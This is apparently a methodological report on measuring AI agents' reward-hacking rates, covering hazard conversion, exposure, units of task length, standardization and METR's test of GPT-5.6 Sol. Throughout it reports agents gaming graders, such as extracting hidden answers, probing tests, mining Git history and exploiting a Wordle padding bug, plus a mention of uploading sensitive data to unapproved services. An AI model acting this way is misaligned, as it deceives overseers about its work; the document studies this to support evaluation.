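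| | One-hour runs | 19-hour runs | All runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Runs with a hack | 24 | 307 | 331 |
| Total length if every run goes to the end | 500 hours | 9,500 hours | 10,000 hours |
| Exposure (time until the first hack or the end) | 490 hours | 6,130 hours | 6,620 hours |

Dividing 331 first hacks by 6,620 hours recovers the true hazard of 0.05 per hour. Dividing by all 10,000 hours gives 0.033, which is less accurate than the figure from the mean length. It is too low because about 3,380 of those hours came after a run's first hack and so could not contain one.

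Epidemiologists call the equivalent quantity person-time. *Standardization of Epidemiological Surveillance of Acute Rheumatic Fever* distinguishes cumulative incidence from the incidence rate. Cumulative incidence divides new cases by the number of people who were free of the disease at the start of the period. The incidence rate divides new cases by person-time, the total time for which researchers followed everyone, even if people joined and left at different dates. A per-run rate such as AISI's 14.1% is a cumulative incidence, with runs in place of people, while the number of hacks per agent hour is an incidence rate.

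Adding up hours corrects for unequal lengths, but the result still describes every hour equally well only if the hazard is constant.

Evaluators seldom publish total exposure, but it can be approximated by multiplying the number of runs by their mean length. The *Data extraction for complex meta-analysis (DECiMAL) guide*, which covers combining medical studies, recommends recording the total person-years at risk and suggests a similar approximation, from the number of patients and average length of follow-up, when a study doesn't give them. The approximation is good when only 1% or 2% of runs contain a hack, because the hours after first hacks are then a tiny part of the total. In the example above, where a third of the runs contain one, it produces the 0.033.

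### A regression for yes-or-no outcomes

An evaluator may know how long each run lasted and whether it contained a hack, but not when the hack happened. The evaluator then can't add up the time before first hacks, but can still estimate the hazard from each run's length and outcome.

Medical researchers face this problem with blood tests that show whether a person has ever had an infection, but not when. *Example 13 for PROC LOGISTIC*, from the statistical software company SAS, estimates yearly infection rates from the share of people in each age group who test positive. A person's age corresponds to a run's length.

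The method rearranges the formula for *p*. Since −ln(1 − *p*) equals λ*T*, taking the logarithm once more gives

ln(−ln(1 − *p*)) = ln λ + ln *T*

The left side is the complementary log-log of *p*. On the right, the run's length appears as a separate term, ln *T*, so ordinary regression software can estimate ln λ from runs of different lengths. ln *T* must enter the regression as an offset, which is a term whose multiplier is fixed at 1 instead of estimated. Fixing the multiplier at 1 assumes a constant hazard, and one way to test that assumption is to let the software estimate the multiplier.

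In the example with one-hour and 19-hour runs, the regression needs only four counts: 24 hacked and 476 clean short runs, and 307 hacked and 193 clean long runs. It gives a hazard of about 0.05 per hour without data on when any hack occurred.

The regression can also compare two models if the analyst adds a term *b* that applies only to runs by the second model. The ratio of the two hazards is e^*b*. For the AISI counts and the assumed lengths of 100 and 60 steps, *b* is 0.39 and e^*b* is 1.48, the same ratio between Sol and GPT-5.4 as in the hand calculation. The regression adds nothing to the hand calculation when each model has only one length, but it is useful when lengths vary within each model's runs or when the analyst also wants to adjust for the task or the harness.

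If the evaluator knows the step at which each first hack occurred, a more detailed version uses one row of data for every step up to and including the first hack, or up to the end of a clean run. Each row records whether the hack happened at that step. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) uses this approach for a different event, the first step at which an agent makes a claim that ends the episode. Episodes last at most 20 steps, so an agent that never makes the claim contributes 20 rows without an event. Its record is censored at step 20, which means we know only that the event hadn't happened by then.

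That study uses a logistic regression, which differs little from the complementary log-log version when the hazard per step is small. The regression includes a separate term for each step, so the hazard can vary from step to step. AISI could in principle fit the same kind of model to its monitor's labels for individual actions.

### Runs that end early because of a hack

So far a run's length has had nothing to do with whether the agent hacked. In practice, an agent that finds the answer in a file may submit it and stop. Suppose an evaluator allows ten hours for each of 100 runs. In 80 of them, the agent works honestly for the full ten hours. In the other 20, it hacks after two hours and the run ends there. (All of these figures are assumptions.) The per-run rate is 20%, and there are at least three ways to turn it into an hourly rate:

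| Calculation | Hacks per hour |
|---|---|
| 20 hacks / 840 hours of exposure | 0.0238 |
| −ln(0.8) / 10, using the time limit | 0.0223 |
| −ln(0.8) / 8.4, using the mean run length | 0.0266 |

The 840 hours are 80 runs of ten hours plus 20 runs of two.

The calculation that gives 0.0266 is mistaken because it uses the mean run length of 8.4 hours, which is below ten only because hacks cut 20 runs short. Hacking therefore raises the result twice, by increasing *p* and by reducing the run length in the denominator. Someone who takes a per-run rate and a mean run length from the same report will make this mistake without noticing, and the error will be largest for the agents that hack most.

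The figure of 0.0223 is a legitimate estimate. It uses only the fact that 80% of runs got through ten hours cleanly, and ignores when the hacks occurred. The 0.0238 also uses their timing, so it is the better estimate if the hazard is constant. (The regression with an offset gives 0.0244 on the same data, because it treats the hacks as having occurred about halfway through the two-hour runs on average.)

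If the 20 agents had hacked after two hours and then carried on for another eight, the total run time would be 1,000 hours, but the exposure would still be 840. The hazard is the chance of a *first* hack given none so far, so time after the first hack doesn't count as exposure. Total run time therefore overstates exposure whenever agents keep working after a hack, and an evaluator needs the step or time of the hack to correct it. CAISI's judges already return the numbers of the messages in which they find cheating, which should be enough to recover the step.

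Runs can also end early because the agent finishes the job without hacking. A run that finishes after three hours contributes three hours of exposure and no event, which causes no problem in estimating the hazard. However, converting the hazard back into a per-run rate requires accounting for these shorter runs. Suppose the hazard is 0.05 per hour and the limit is ten hours, but half of the jobs take only two hours and the rest use all ten. Using ten hours for every job predicts hacks in 39% of runs, while the correct figure is about 24%. *Pitfalls in time-to-event analysis of registry data* describes the same error in medical statistics. If a different event has made the event of interest impossible, an analysis that treats the patient as lost to follow-up will overestimate how many patients ever have the event of interest.

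### Hacks that bunch at the start

In the example with 100 runs, all 20 hacks came at the two-hour mark. With a constant hazard of 0.0238 per hour, only four or five would have come in the first two hours, and the rest would have been spread over the remaining eight. The 200 hours of exposure up to the two-hour mark contained all 20 hacks, a rate of 0.10 per hour, and the 640 hours after it contained none. For a two-hour job, the average rate of 0.0238 would put the chance of a hack below 5%, but 20 of the 100 runs had contained one by then.

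The gap between 0.0223 and 0.0238 was already a mild sign of this. The two calculations would have agreed if the hacks had occurred after 4.8 hours on average, which is about the average expected under a constant hazard in runs of up to ten hours.

Splitting the time into intervals is also the standard remedy for a hazard that changes over time. *Individual patient data meta-analysis of survival data using Poisson regression models* divides each patient's follow-up this way and assumes a constant hazard only within each interval, again with the logarithm of time at risk as an offset. For a coding agent, the intervals might be the first ten minutes, the rest of the first hour, and the remaining time. Each interval needs enough hacks for a usable estimate, which is hard to achieve when there are only 20 in the whole evaluation.

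The evidence on real agents is mixed. SWE-Marathon's runs with attempted hacks used few tokens, which suggests that many agents turned to hacking early and stopped soon afterwards. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) offers more direct support for early bunching. It describes a detector that gives each run a hack score. The researchers deleted one action at a time from 200 sampled runs and measured how much the score changed. In the runs with hacks, about 54% of the total change came from actions in the first fifth of the run.

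In *BenchShield*, Zheng, Di and colleagues (2026) found that hacks occurred later in the run. Their annotators read 456 runs from three public benchmarks and marked where each stage of a hack occurred. The median first attempt came 60% of the way through the run, and the median first success came at 76%. Agents usually did some legitimate work before hacking.

These results conflict less than they appear to. The detector responds to any action that makes a run look like a hack, and its developers repeatedly saw agents inspect the grader or the tests first and exploit them later. Zheng and colleagues also found that this inspection starts early. An evaluator who counts probing the grader as an attempt, as Desai and colleagues do, will therefore record earlier events than one who counts only the exploit.

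A median position of 60% also doesn't show that the hazard rises during a run. If hacks were rare, the hazard constant and the runs equal in length, first attempts would be spread evenly along the run, with a median of about 50%. But if agents stop soon after a hack, the hack falls near the end of the run even if it happened after five minutes, which raises the median. Determining whether the hazard rises requires the actual times or step numbers.

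The work an agent is doing may affect its rate of reward hacking more than elapsed time does. Thaman gave agents chains of one to seven subtasks. Exploit rates were low for chains of one or two, rose moderately up to four, jumped at five and then leveled off or fell slightly. An average hazard per subtask would hide the jump at five. The fifth subtask was the first that the grader checked against criteria hidden from the agent, so the agent could no longer confirm for itself that its work would pass.

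### First hacks and all hacks

Everything above concerns the first hack in a run. Some evaluators could also count every hack, and the two counts can differ considerably. Zheng and colleagues found 419 separate episodes of hacking in 314 runs. Of those runs, 234 had one episode each and the other 80 had 185 between them, or about 2.3 each. Treating every episode as a first hack would therefore raise the number of events by a third. (The 314 runs are 69% of the 456 that the team examined, but this isn't a per-run rate for ordinary use. The team selected the 456 from more than 31,000, and in some of them the agents had been deliberately induced to hack.)

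The total depends on what counts as a separate hack. Zheng and colleagues treated repeated attempts by the same route as one episode and attempts by independent routes as different episodes. An agent that edits the same test file ten times has hacked once under that rule, but an evaluator who counted flagged actions might report ten hacks.

Hacks also tend to cluster. In another experiment, Roth and colleagues had three models play sequences of ten games of Wordle, a word-guessing game, with the solution in a hidden file. Each model played 20 sequences and remembered its earlier games within a sequence. Often a model played several games before it first used the file, but after that it almost certainly used it again. The hazard of a first hack was therefore not constant, and another hack was much more likely than the first.

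*Comparison of statistical methods for the analysis of recurrent adverse events* recommends event-count models when one event doesn't affect the next. Otherwise, the analysis has to account for earlier events. For an agent, that could be as simple as estimating one hazard before a run's first hack and another after it.

An invented example shows the difference. Two agents each complete 100 ten-hour runs and hack in 20 of them. The first agent hacks once in each of those 20 runs, and the second hacks five times in each. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose every first hack comes five hours into the run.

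| | Agent that hacks once | Agent that hacks five times |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with a hack | 20 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Exposure to a first hack | 900 hours | 900 hours |
| First hacks per hour | 0.022 | 0.022 |
| All hacks | 20 | 100 |
| Total run time | 1,000 hours | 1,000 hours |
| All hacks per hour | 0.02 | 0.10 |

The two rates have different exposures. An agent that has already hacked can hack again, so the exposure for the rate of all hacks includes every hour of every run.

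A company that wants to know whether an overnight run will be free of hacks needs the rate of first hacks, and the two agents are equally risky by that measure. If its engineers have to find and repair each hack, the company needs the rate of all hacks, because the second agent will give them five times as much work. Multiplying that rate by the planned hours gives the expected number of hacks in similar runs, even if the hacks cluster. But the rate of all hacks can't be used as a hazard. For the second agent, a hazard of 0.10 per hour would predict at least one hack in 63% of ten-hour runs, but only 20% had one.

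An intervention can also change one rate and not the other. *Interpreting the PISCES trial on fish oil in hemodialysis patients* describes an earlier trial of statins in dialysis patients that showed no clear benefit for first events, although a later analysis suggested fewer subsequent ones. Similarly, a monitor that warns an agent after each hack might prevent most repeats without changing the share of runs with a hack.

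## Choosing the unit of length: steps, tokens, agent hours or human hours

The conversion formulas work with any measure of length, and the choice of measure can change the result far more than the choice of formula. A programming job that takes a person a working day may take an agent less than an hour, so a rate in "hacks per hour" is hard to interpret unless the evaluator specifies human hours or agent hours. Evaluators can also count steps or tokens. A task's measured length in any of these units can change for reasons unrelated to the agent's honesty.

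### Steps, tokens and agent hours

Steps are the easiest unit to count because every tool call appears in the log. Their number doesn't depend on hardware speed, but it does depend on the harness. If one harness runs a single command per call and another lets the agent chain three together, the same work might take 300 steps in the first and 100 in the second. The rate per step would then be three times as high in the second, even though the agent did nothing differently. Rates per step are therefore safest to compare within a single harness.

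Tokens measure how much text the model processes. The count depends heavily on reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model writes to itself before it acts. At high effort, a model may write several times as much between actions. Different models also divide the same text into different numbers of tokens.

A token count also depends on whether the evaluator includes the text the model reads. If each step adds 500 tokens (an assumed figure), a 300-step run produces a history of 150,000 tokens, but the model reads about 22 million because it rereads the growing history at every step. Doubling the number of steps would roughly quadruple the tokens read. For a hazard, the tokens the model writes are a better unit of length.

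An agent hour is an hour of one agent's running time, including any time it spends waiting for a test suite or a build to finish. METR says in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that it doesn't report exact running times because they vary greatly with the company serving the model and the setup. They also vary between models. In simulations by OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra needed roughly 40 minutes per task on OSWorld 2.0, a computer-use test, while GPT-5.6 Sol needed roughly 75. If both models hacked the same share of those tasks, Astra's hazard per agent hour would be 1.9 times Sol's only because it finished sooner. OpenAI also updated its Codex harness to speed up this kind of work, so a software update can make an hourly rate outdated.

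When several agents work at once, running time can mean either elapsed time or total agent time. Four agents that each work for ten hours take ten hours by the clock but put in 40 agent hours. The exposure is 40 agent hours, because any of the four could hack at any time. Dividing the number of hacks by the elapsed time would make the rate four times too high.

### Human time and METR's time horizon

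Human time is how long a skilled person needs to complete the task. Evaluators publish this measure of length most often, and METR's time horizon has made it familiar. A model's time horizon is the human time of tasks that the model is predicted to complete with 50% probability.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the method with a suite of 170 tasks. The shortest take a person a few seconds, such as picking the file most likely to contain a password. Writing a script to convert data from one format to another takes about an hour, and writing custom GPU code to speed up a tool for testing trading strategies takes eight hours.

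METR timed most of the longer tasks by hiring professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, who worked in the same environment as the agents and earned bonuses for success and speed. A task's human time is the geometric mean of the times of its successful attempts. For example, attempts of 4 and 16 hours give 8 hours, the square root of 4 × 16, while the ordinary average would be 10. The geometric mean keeps one very slow attempt from dominating the result. Researchers estimated the times of 21 tasks themselves.

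A few machine-learning research tasks from RE-Bench had no natural end point because people were supposed to get the best result they could. The team assigned each of these tasks a length of eight hours. An agent succeeded if it reached the average score of people who spent seven to nine hours on the task.

Each agent then attempted each task about eight times (METR now uses six runs). For each model, the team fitted a curve relating success to human time:

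chance of success = σ(β(log *h* − log *t*))

Here *t* is the task's human time, *h* is the model's time horizon, and β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The logistic function, σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)), turns any number into a probability. Since σ(0) is 50%, a model has a 50% chance of succeeding at a task whose human time equals its horizon.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, had a horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% chance of success on tasks of about 15 minutes. With natural logarithms, those two points imply a β of about 1, so the odds of success are about *h* divided by *t*. For an eight-hour task, the odds would be 59 to 480, or a chance of about 11%.

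None of this measures how long the agent runs, so a model with a 12-hour horizon may never have worked for 12 hours. METR notes that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, largely because they take fewer actions. They can often write code in one go and need to look up less. The gap can be much wider on very large jobs. SWE-Marathon gave its agents at most 10 hours for jobs that would take an expert at least a full working week.

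Dividing a per-run rate by a model's horizon would also be a mistake, because the horizon describes what the model can do rather than how long the tasks in a particular test were. If two models each hacked 10% of the same tasks, and one had a horizon of one hour and the other 12 hours, dividing by the horizon would make the more capable model look 12 times safer. The horizon may also depend on the hacks themselves, as METR (2026) found with GPT-5.6 Sol. The right length is the human time of the tasks the agent attempted.

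Human time is worth publishing because one measurement per task works for every current and future model, regardless of harness or chip speed. A hack can't shorten it either, so it avoids the problem of runs that end early because the agent cheated. But human time doesn't strictly measure exposure. On an eight-hour task, an agent that copies the answer in two steps is counted the same as one that works honestly through 300.

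### How reliable the human times are

A task's length in human hours depends on who does it. When Kwa and colleagues timed people on a small set of problems from METR's own code, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the programmers who maintained the code. METR advises readers to treat its times as those of someone new to the project, such as a freelancer. By that ratio, an eight-hour task might take a maintainer 27 to 96 minutes.

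The number of human hours a task takes also depends on the person's tools. METR screened out attempts by people who had used disallowed AI tools. People can do much more work in an hour with current AI assistance. In METR's pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), for example, people tried to speed up a model-training program. Those with Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of active work to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight.

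*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculates the horizons to allow for uncertainty in the human times. A systematic error as large as the spread between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Accounting for people's failed attempts would raise them by 28% to 47%.

Human task times are least certain for long tasks, which matter most to anyone planning to leave an agent alone for days. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) expanded the suite to 228 tasks, 31 of which take a person eight hours or more. METR had timed people on only five of those 31 and estimated the rest. It also revised the human times of 26 existing tasks, which would change any hack rate per human hour based on them, even with no new agent runs.

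METR considers horizons above 16 hours unreliable on this suite. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, only five of the suite's tasks take a person that long. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) illustrates the resulting uncertainty with Opus 4.6, whose horizon was estimated at about 12 hours (95% confidence interval: 5.3 to 66 hours).

METR updated its measurements again in November 2026, in the post *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the update adds tasks that should take people far longer than those in the original suite. But most of the human times in the new suite are estimates, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). A hack rate per human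 hour on the longest tasks would therefore still rest largely on guesses about how long those tasks take people.

Human time also tracks difficulty for AI unevenly. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for AI hardly increases between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, though it rises fairly steadily outside that range. If agents hack mainly when a task is hard for them, a 3-minute task and a 30-minute task could have the same hacking rate per run. The longer task would then have a tenth of the hazard per human hour, only because the same rate is divided by ten times as much human time.

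### Two readings of a week

Suppose a task takes a person eight hours. An agent finishes it in 40 minutes and 300 steps, and 10% of its runs contain a hack. (All of these figures are assumptions, including that every run has the same length.) The hazard summed over a run is −ln(0.9), or 0.105. Dividing it by each length gives three rates:

| Unit | Length of the task | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Human hours | 8 | 0.0132 per human hour |
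| Agent hours | 0.667 | 0.158 per agent hour |
| Steps | 300 | 0.00035 per step |

A normal working week is 40 human hours, or five of these tasks. The chance of at least one hack in a week of work is therefore 1 − 0.9^5, or 41%.

But an agent can run day and night, and a week of that is 168 agent hours. At 0.158 per hour, the summed hazard is about 26.5, so by the formula the chance of a week without a hack is about three in a trillion. The same test results therefore support both a 41% chance of a hack in a week and near certainty.

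The two answers describe very different amounts of work. The agent would finish the 40 human hours of work in 3 hours and 20 minutes. In 168 agent hours, it would complete 252 tasks, which would take a person 2,016 hours, or about 50 working weeks. The 41% applies to a manager handing over one employee's weekly workload. A manager who plans to run the agent around the clock that week should expect hacks, probably in a couple of dozen runs.

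Both answers assume a constant hazard, though for separate tasks it is enough that each run has the same independent 10% chance of a hack. Even this is doubtful, so the three-in-a-trillion figure shouldn't be taken literally. If one kind of task produced most of the hacks, a week without that kind could easily have no hacks.

For a single 40-hour project, one also has to assume that the agent is no more likely to hack in the fifth eight hours of work than in the first. Eight-hour tasks can't test that assumption. METR makes a similar distinction when it defines a task. It would count a thousand one-hour math problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many people could work on them in parallel. Debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems, can't be divided up this way.

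Uncertainty about human time affects only the first answer. If the eight hours were wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, the 41% could be anywhere from about 20% to 70%. The rate per agent hour would stay the same, because agent time is measured with a clock.

### Matching the unit to the question

Human hours are usually the best unit for comparing models. When two models attempt the same tasks, dividing by human hours doesn't make the faster one look worse, and if the tasks are equally long, it ranks the models in the same order as their per-run rates. When the suites differ, human hours still account for the size of the tasks, but not for their difficulty or the number of loopholes.

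Someone planning human checks needs to measure length in steps or agent hours. If a company accepts a 5% chance of a first hack between checks, the hazard allowed per interval is −ln(0.95), or about 0.051. That is slightly less than half the hazard of a full run, so a check is due after about 146 steps or 19 minutes. Steps are easier for a reviewer who reads logs, while one who must be available at set times needs agent hours. The interval also corresponds to 3.9 human hours, which roughly indicates how much work there is to review but doesn't help schedule the checks.

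A run limit has to use a unit that the harness can enforce, which rules out human hours. METR limits its runs by both tokens and time. A token limit has the advantage that a slow server doesn't use it up.

In the example, a 19-minute limit would keep the chance of a hack below 5% but would stop the agent about halfway through a 40-minute job. For work like this, regular checks are more useful than a short limit.

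An evaluator with runs of many lengths can also use the data to help choose the unit, by fitting the complementary log-log regression once with steps and once with human hours and seeing which multiplier is closer to 1, the value for a constant hazard. A multiplier near zero would suggest that length in that unit hardly affects the per-run rate, which would then be better left unconverted. The multiplier for steps needs some caution, because hacks that cut runs short will lower it.

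Evaluators should publish at least two measures of task length, which are how long the tasks take a human and either the agent's steps or its running time. If they published only human time, a reader of the example couldn't work out how much hacking to expect in a week of continuous running. Running time alone wouldn't let the reader distinguish a model that hacks more from one that works faster.

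Evaluators can easily publish the length of the agent's runs, since the logs already contain it. Human times are expensive to collect. Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 attempts by people, totaling 2,529 hours. An evaluator who can't afford this can publish estimates labeled as such, as METR did for most of its long tasks. If an evaluator reports only one measure of the agent's work, steps are probably the better choice, provided the report names the harness. A reader who needs hours can then time a few runs on their own setup.

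## Differences in task mix, difficulty and instructions

Two evaluators can measure task length in the same unit and convert their rates correctly but still get results that aren't comparable, because their tasks or instructions differ. One suite may have more long tasks, harder tasks or more tasks with loopholes. Any of these differences can change a hack rate by more than the gap between two models.

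### How a task mix can reverse a ranking

Take two invented models. Model X hacks in 1% of half-hour runs and 20% of eight-hour runs. Model Y hacks in 2% and 25%, so it is worse at both lengths. One evaluator tests X on a suite where 90% of the runs are long, and another tests Y on a suite where 90% are short. Each does 1,000 runs:

| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Half-hour runs | 100 | 900 |
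| Half-hour runs with a hack | 1 | 18 |
| Eight-hour runs | 900 | 100 |
| Eight-hour runs with a hack | 180 | 25 |
| Per-run rate | 18.1% | 4.3% |

X's published hacking rate is four times Y's. Both evaluators counted correctly, and the rates differ because X was tested mostly on the kind of task where both models hack more.

Converting to hours helps in this case. X's hazard is −ln(0.99)/0.5, or 0.020 per hour, in the short runs and −ln(0.8)/8, or 0.028, in the long ones. Y's is 0.040 in the short runs and 0.036 in the long ones. Both of X's hazards are lower than both of Y's, so any average over hours ranks the models correctly. Even dividing total hacks by total run time ranks them correctly, giving 0.025 per hour for X (181 hacks in 7,250 hours) and 0.034 for Y (43 in 1,250).

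An hourly rate is independent of the task mix only if the hazard is the same at every task length, and for X and Y it isn't. Suppose a third model hacks in 5% of its runs regardless of their length. On Y's suite it would hack 50 times in 1,250 hours, or 0.040 per hour. On X's suite it would hack 50 times in 7,250 hours, or 0.007 per hour. The same model would look almost six times worse on Y's suite.

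### Direct standardization

Public health researchers have the same difficulty when they compare death rates in a town full of retirees and a town full of young families. Their usual remedy is direct standardization, which estimates what each rate would be if both populations had the same make-up. For hack rates it takes four steps:

1. Sort the tasks into length bands. Human time is a good measure for this, because a hack can't move a task into the wrong band.
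2. Calculate each model's per-run rate within each band.
3. Choose one set of weights for the bands, adding up to 100%, and use it for every model.
4. Multiply each band's rate by its weight and add the results.

With equal weights, X's standardized rate is 0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 20%, or 10.5%, and Y's is 13.5%. Other weights give other rates:

| Common task mix | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| 90% short, 10% long | 2.9% | 4.3% |
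| 50% short, 50% long | 10.5% | 13.5% |
| 10% short, 90% long | 18.1% | 22.7% |

X ranks ahead in every row because it has the lower rate in both bands. When neither model is better in every band, the ranking depends on the weights. A model that hacked in 3% of short runs and 18% of long ones would do worse than X on a mostly short mix and better on a mostly long one. The weights should therefore match the work the reader has in mind, and a standardized rate is of little use without its weights.

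An evaluator can also draw the tasks from real use, which makes weighting unnecessary for that kind of use. OpenAI did this for GPT-5.6 Sol with coding tasks from its own employees. In about 0.25% of them, Sol did something that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, as Transformer reports. (This covers harms such as uploading sensitive data to unapproved services, so it isn't a reward-hacking rate.)

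Standardizing an hourly rate requires weighting by share of hours instead of share of runs. If half the runs last half an hour and the other half last eight hours, the long runs account for 94% of the hours. With those weights, X's hazard is 0.027 per hour and Y's is 0.036.

Standardizing can also give a lot of weight to very little data. X's 1% on short tasks comes from a single hack in 100 runs. Two more hacks would have made it 3%, and X's rate on the mostly short mix would then be 4.7%, worse than Y's 4.3%. Estimating the rate of a rare event requires many runs in each length band. In a January note on the limits of its time horizons, METR (2026) estimated that measuring what models can do with 99% reliability would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each length band, more than its whole suite contains. Measuring a 1% hack rate requires a similar amount of data, since 300 runs at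 that rate contain only three hacks on average.

### An emptied band: METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol

A standardized rate is imprecise when some bands have little data, and it can't be calculated when a band is empty. If nobody has run Y on eight-hour tasks, there is no rate to multiply by the weight for long tasks. An analyst could leave long tasks out for both models, but then the comparison would cover only short tasks. Merging the empty band with a neighboring one would again compare the models on tasks of different lengths within the merged band, and extrapolating from shorter tasks means guessing the missing rate.

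A band can also lose data after testing, depending on what the evaluator does with hacked runs. This happened in June 2026, when METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, which is how long humans take on tasks that a model is expected to complete 50% of the time. METR counted it as cheating when the model improved its performance by exploiting bugs in the environment or using disallowed strategies. On one task, Sol put exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests. On another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

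METR calculated the horizon in three ways, counting the hacked runs as failures, dropping them, or counting them as successes. The effect is easiest to see on single tasks. Suppose that in METR's usual six runs of task A, the model hacks three times, succeeds honestly once and fails honestly twice, while on task B it hacks all six times. (Both tasks are invented.)

| Treatment of hacked runs | Success rate on task A | Success rate on task B | Sol's actual time horizon (95% confidence interval) |
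|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 1 of 6 (17%) | 0 of 6 (0%) | 11.3 hours (5 to 40) |
| Drop | 1 of 3 (33%) | No data | 71 hours (13 to 11,400) |
| Count as successes | 4 of 6 (67%) | 6 of 6 (100%) | Over 270 hours |

METR's standard method counts hacks as failures, so it measures what the model achieved honestly. This probably understates the model's ability, because an agent that took a shortcut may have been able to do the work without it, as Cursor's sealed test of Opus 4.8 Max suggested.

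Dropping the hacked runs assumes that they would otherwise have gone like the remaining runs. If the model hacks mainly where it is struggling, the remaining runs are disproportionately easy. Dropping Sol's hacks left METR with no data for several informative long tasks. This helps explain the wide confidence interval, whose upper end is more than five years of full-time human work.

Counting hacks as successes means accepting the grader's result even when the agent has manipulated the grader. This gives a figure of 270 hours, far beyond the range in which METR trusts its suite. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

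Whether hacks were counted as failures or successes used to matter much less. When METR evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in late 2025, its time horizon was 2 hours 42 minutes with hacks as failures and 3 hours 50 minutes with hacks as successes, a ratio of 1.4, compared with at least 24 for Sol.

Calculating a hack rate, unlike a success rate, doesn't require dropping hacked runs, so METR's data could in principle provide a rate for each length band. But METR reported only that Sol's detected cheating rate was higher than that of any public model it had tested on its ReAct harness, which has the model alternate between reasoning and acting. This comparison uses the same harness and presumably most of the same tasks, so it is fairer than comparing models' rates from different suites. However, it doesn't show whether Sol hacked in 5% of its runs or 50%, so it can't be converted into a rate per hour.

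The gap between 11.3 and 270 hours isn't enough to determine the hacking rate either. How much each hack changes the horizon depends on the task's length and the results of the model's other runs, so a few hacks on the longest tasks could account for much of the gap.

### Separating length from difficulty

Standardizing by length makes the suites equal only in length. Tasks of similar length can still differ greatly in difficulty. METR found that among tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time at about a third, failed every time at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

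Long tasks also tend to be harder, so agents might hack more on them because of the difficulty rather than the extra time. To tell which, researchers have to vary difficulty independently of length. Roth and colleagues came close with three games: Wordle, the sliding-tile 15-puzzle, and Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks between pegs. Five models played each game at five levels of difficulty, ten times per level. The models could cheat by reading a hidden solution file or exploiting a bug in the game's code. For most models and games, the hack rate rose steadily with difficulty.

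In Tower of Hanoi, difficulty and length rise together. The shortest solution takes 7 moves with three disks and 127 with seven, the hardest level. Wordle is more informative because the researchers made it harder by cutting the number of guesses from six to two, which also made it shorter, at least in guesses. Looking through files didn't use up a turn. Even if the per-run rate had stayed the same, the hazard per guess would have tripled.

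In one published Wordle example, a model playing the two-guess version read the game's source code and found that the program pads any guess shorter than five letters with letters from the secret word. The model then planned to submit a single letter and work out the word from the feedback.

Ten games per level is a small sample, and a word game is very different from software engineering. Efroni also found more hacking on harder tasks, this time in coding, but the result is harder to interpret because the study graded difficulty by how long the models took to solve each task honestly. Easy tasks took up to 5 minutes, medium tasks took 5 to 15, and hard tasks either took longer or had no solution from any model. The result could therefore also be described as more hacking on longer tasks. There is some reason to doubt that elapsed time was the main cause, since half of the first hacks came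 within the first quarter of the run.

Thaman used longer chains of subtasks as a proxy for longer agent work. Exploits jumped at the fifth subtask, but the hidden checks also began there, so the jump can't be attributed to length alone.

In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) tested frontier coding models on problems they hadn't seen before, in an environment where the answers couldn't leak. Nearly every model tried to find the answers anyway. The models searched the project's Git history for the official fix, inspected Git's internal database, and searched the file system for a newer copy of the source code or for hidden tests. They did this mostly on the hardest problems. Gui argues that the models acquired this habit in training environments that leaked answers.

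If hacking depends more on difficulty than on time, an hourly rate measured on one kind of work will poorly predict hacking on another. A week of routine edits might produce fewer hacks than an hour spent on a bug that the agent can't fix. A rate measured on short, very hard tasks would then greatly overestimate the hacking in that week.

An evaluator with enough data can sort tasks by both length and difficulty and standardize over the combinations. Three bands of each would split METR's 228 tasks into nine groups, with an average of about 25 tasks per group. But if long, easy tasks are rare, their group will be nearly empty. Difficulty also has to be measured from honest runs, as in Efroni's study, because a successful hack makes a hard task look easy.

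### Tasks with no loophole

The share of tasks with loopholes also varies between suites. In *Terminal Wrench*, Bercovich, Segal and colleagues (2026) took 1,860 tasks from five public command-line benchmarks and told agents to look for ways to pass without solving the task as intended. More than 40,000 attempts produced 395 candidate tasks. After more thorough testing, they confirmed that 331 of the 1,860 tasks, or about 18%, were hackable. The share ranged from 12.9% in one benchmark to 24.0% in another.

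The remaining tasks dilute the rate of successful hacks. If the evaluator runs every task equally often, then

per-run rate = share of tasks with a loophole × chance that the agent exploits one

An agent that exploits a loophole 30% of the time when there is one would hack in 3.9% of runs on the benchmark with the fewest hackable tasks and 7.2% on the one with the most. The same agent would hack in 30% of runs on a suite like Efroni's, which has a planted loophole in every task.

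Hourly rates have the same problem, because hours spent on tasks with no loophole shouldn't count as exposure to successful hacks. Suppose an agent works for 1,000 hours, 180 of them on hackable tasks, and hacks nine times. Its rate is 0.009 per hour of all work but 0.05 per hour of exposure. The first rate predicts how much the agent will hack on more of the same work, while the second is better for comparing it with an agent from another suite.

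The dilution is weaker for attempted hacks, because agents also look for loopholes that don't exist. In Gui's environment, the rate of successful answer retrieval would have been zero no matter how often the models tried.

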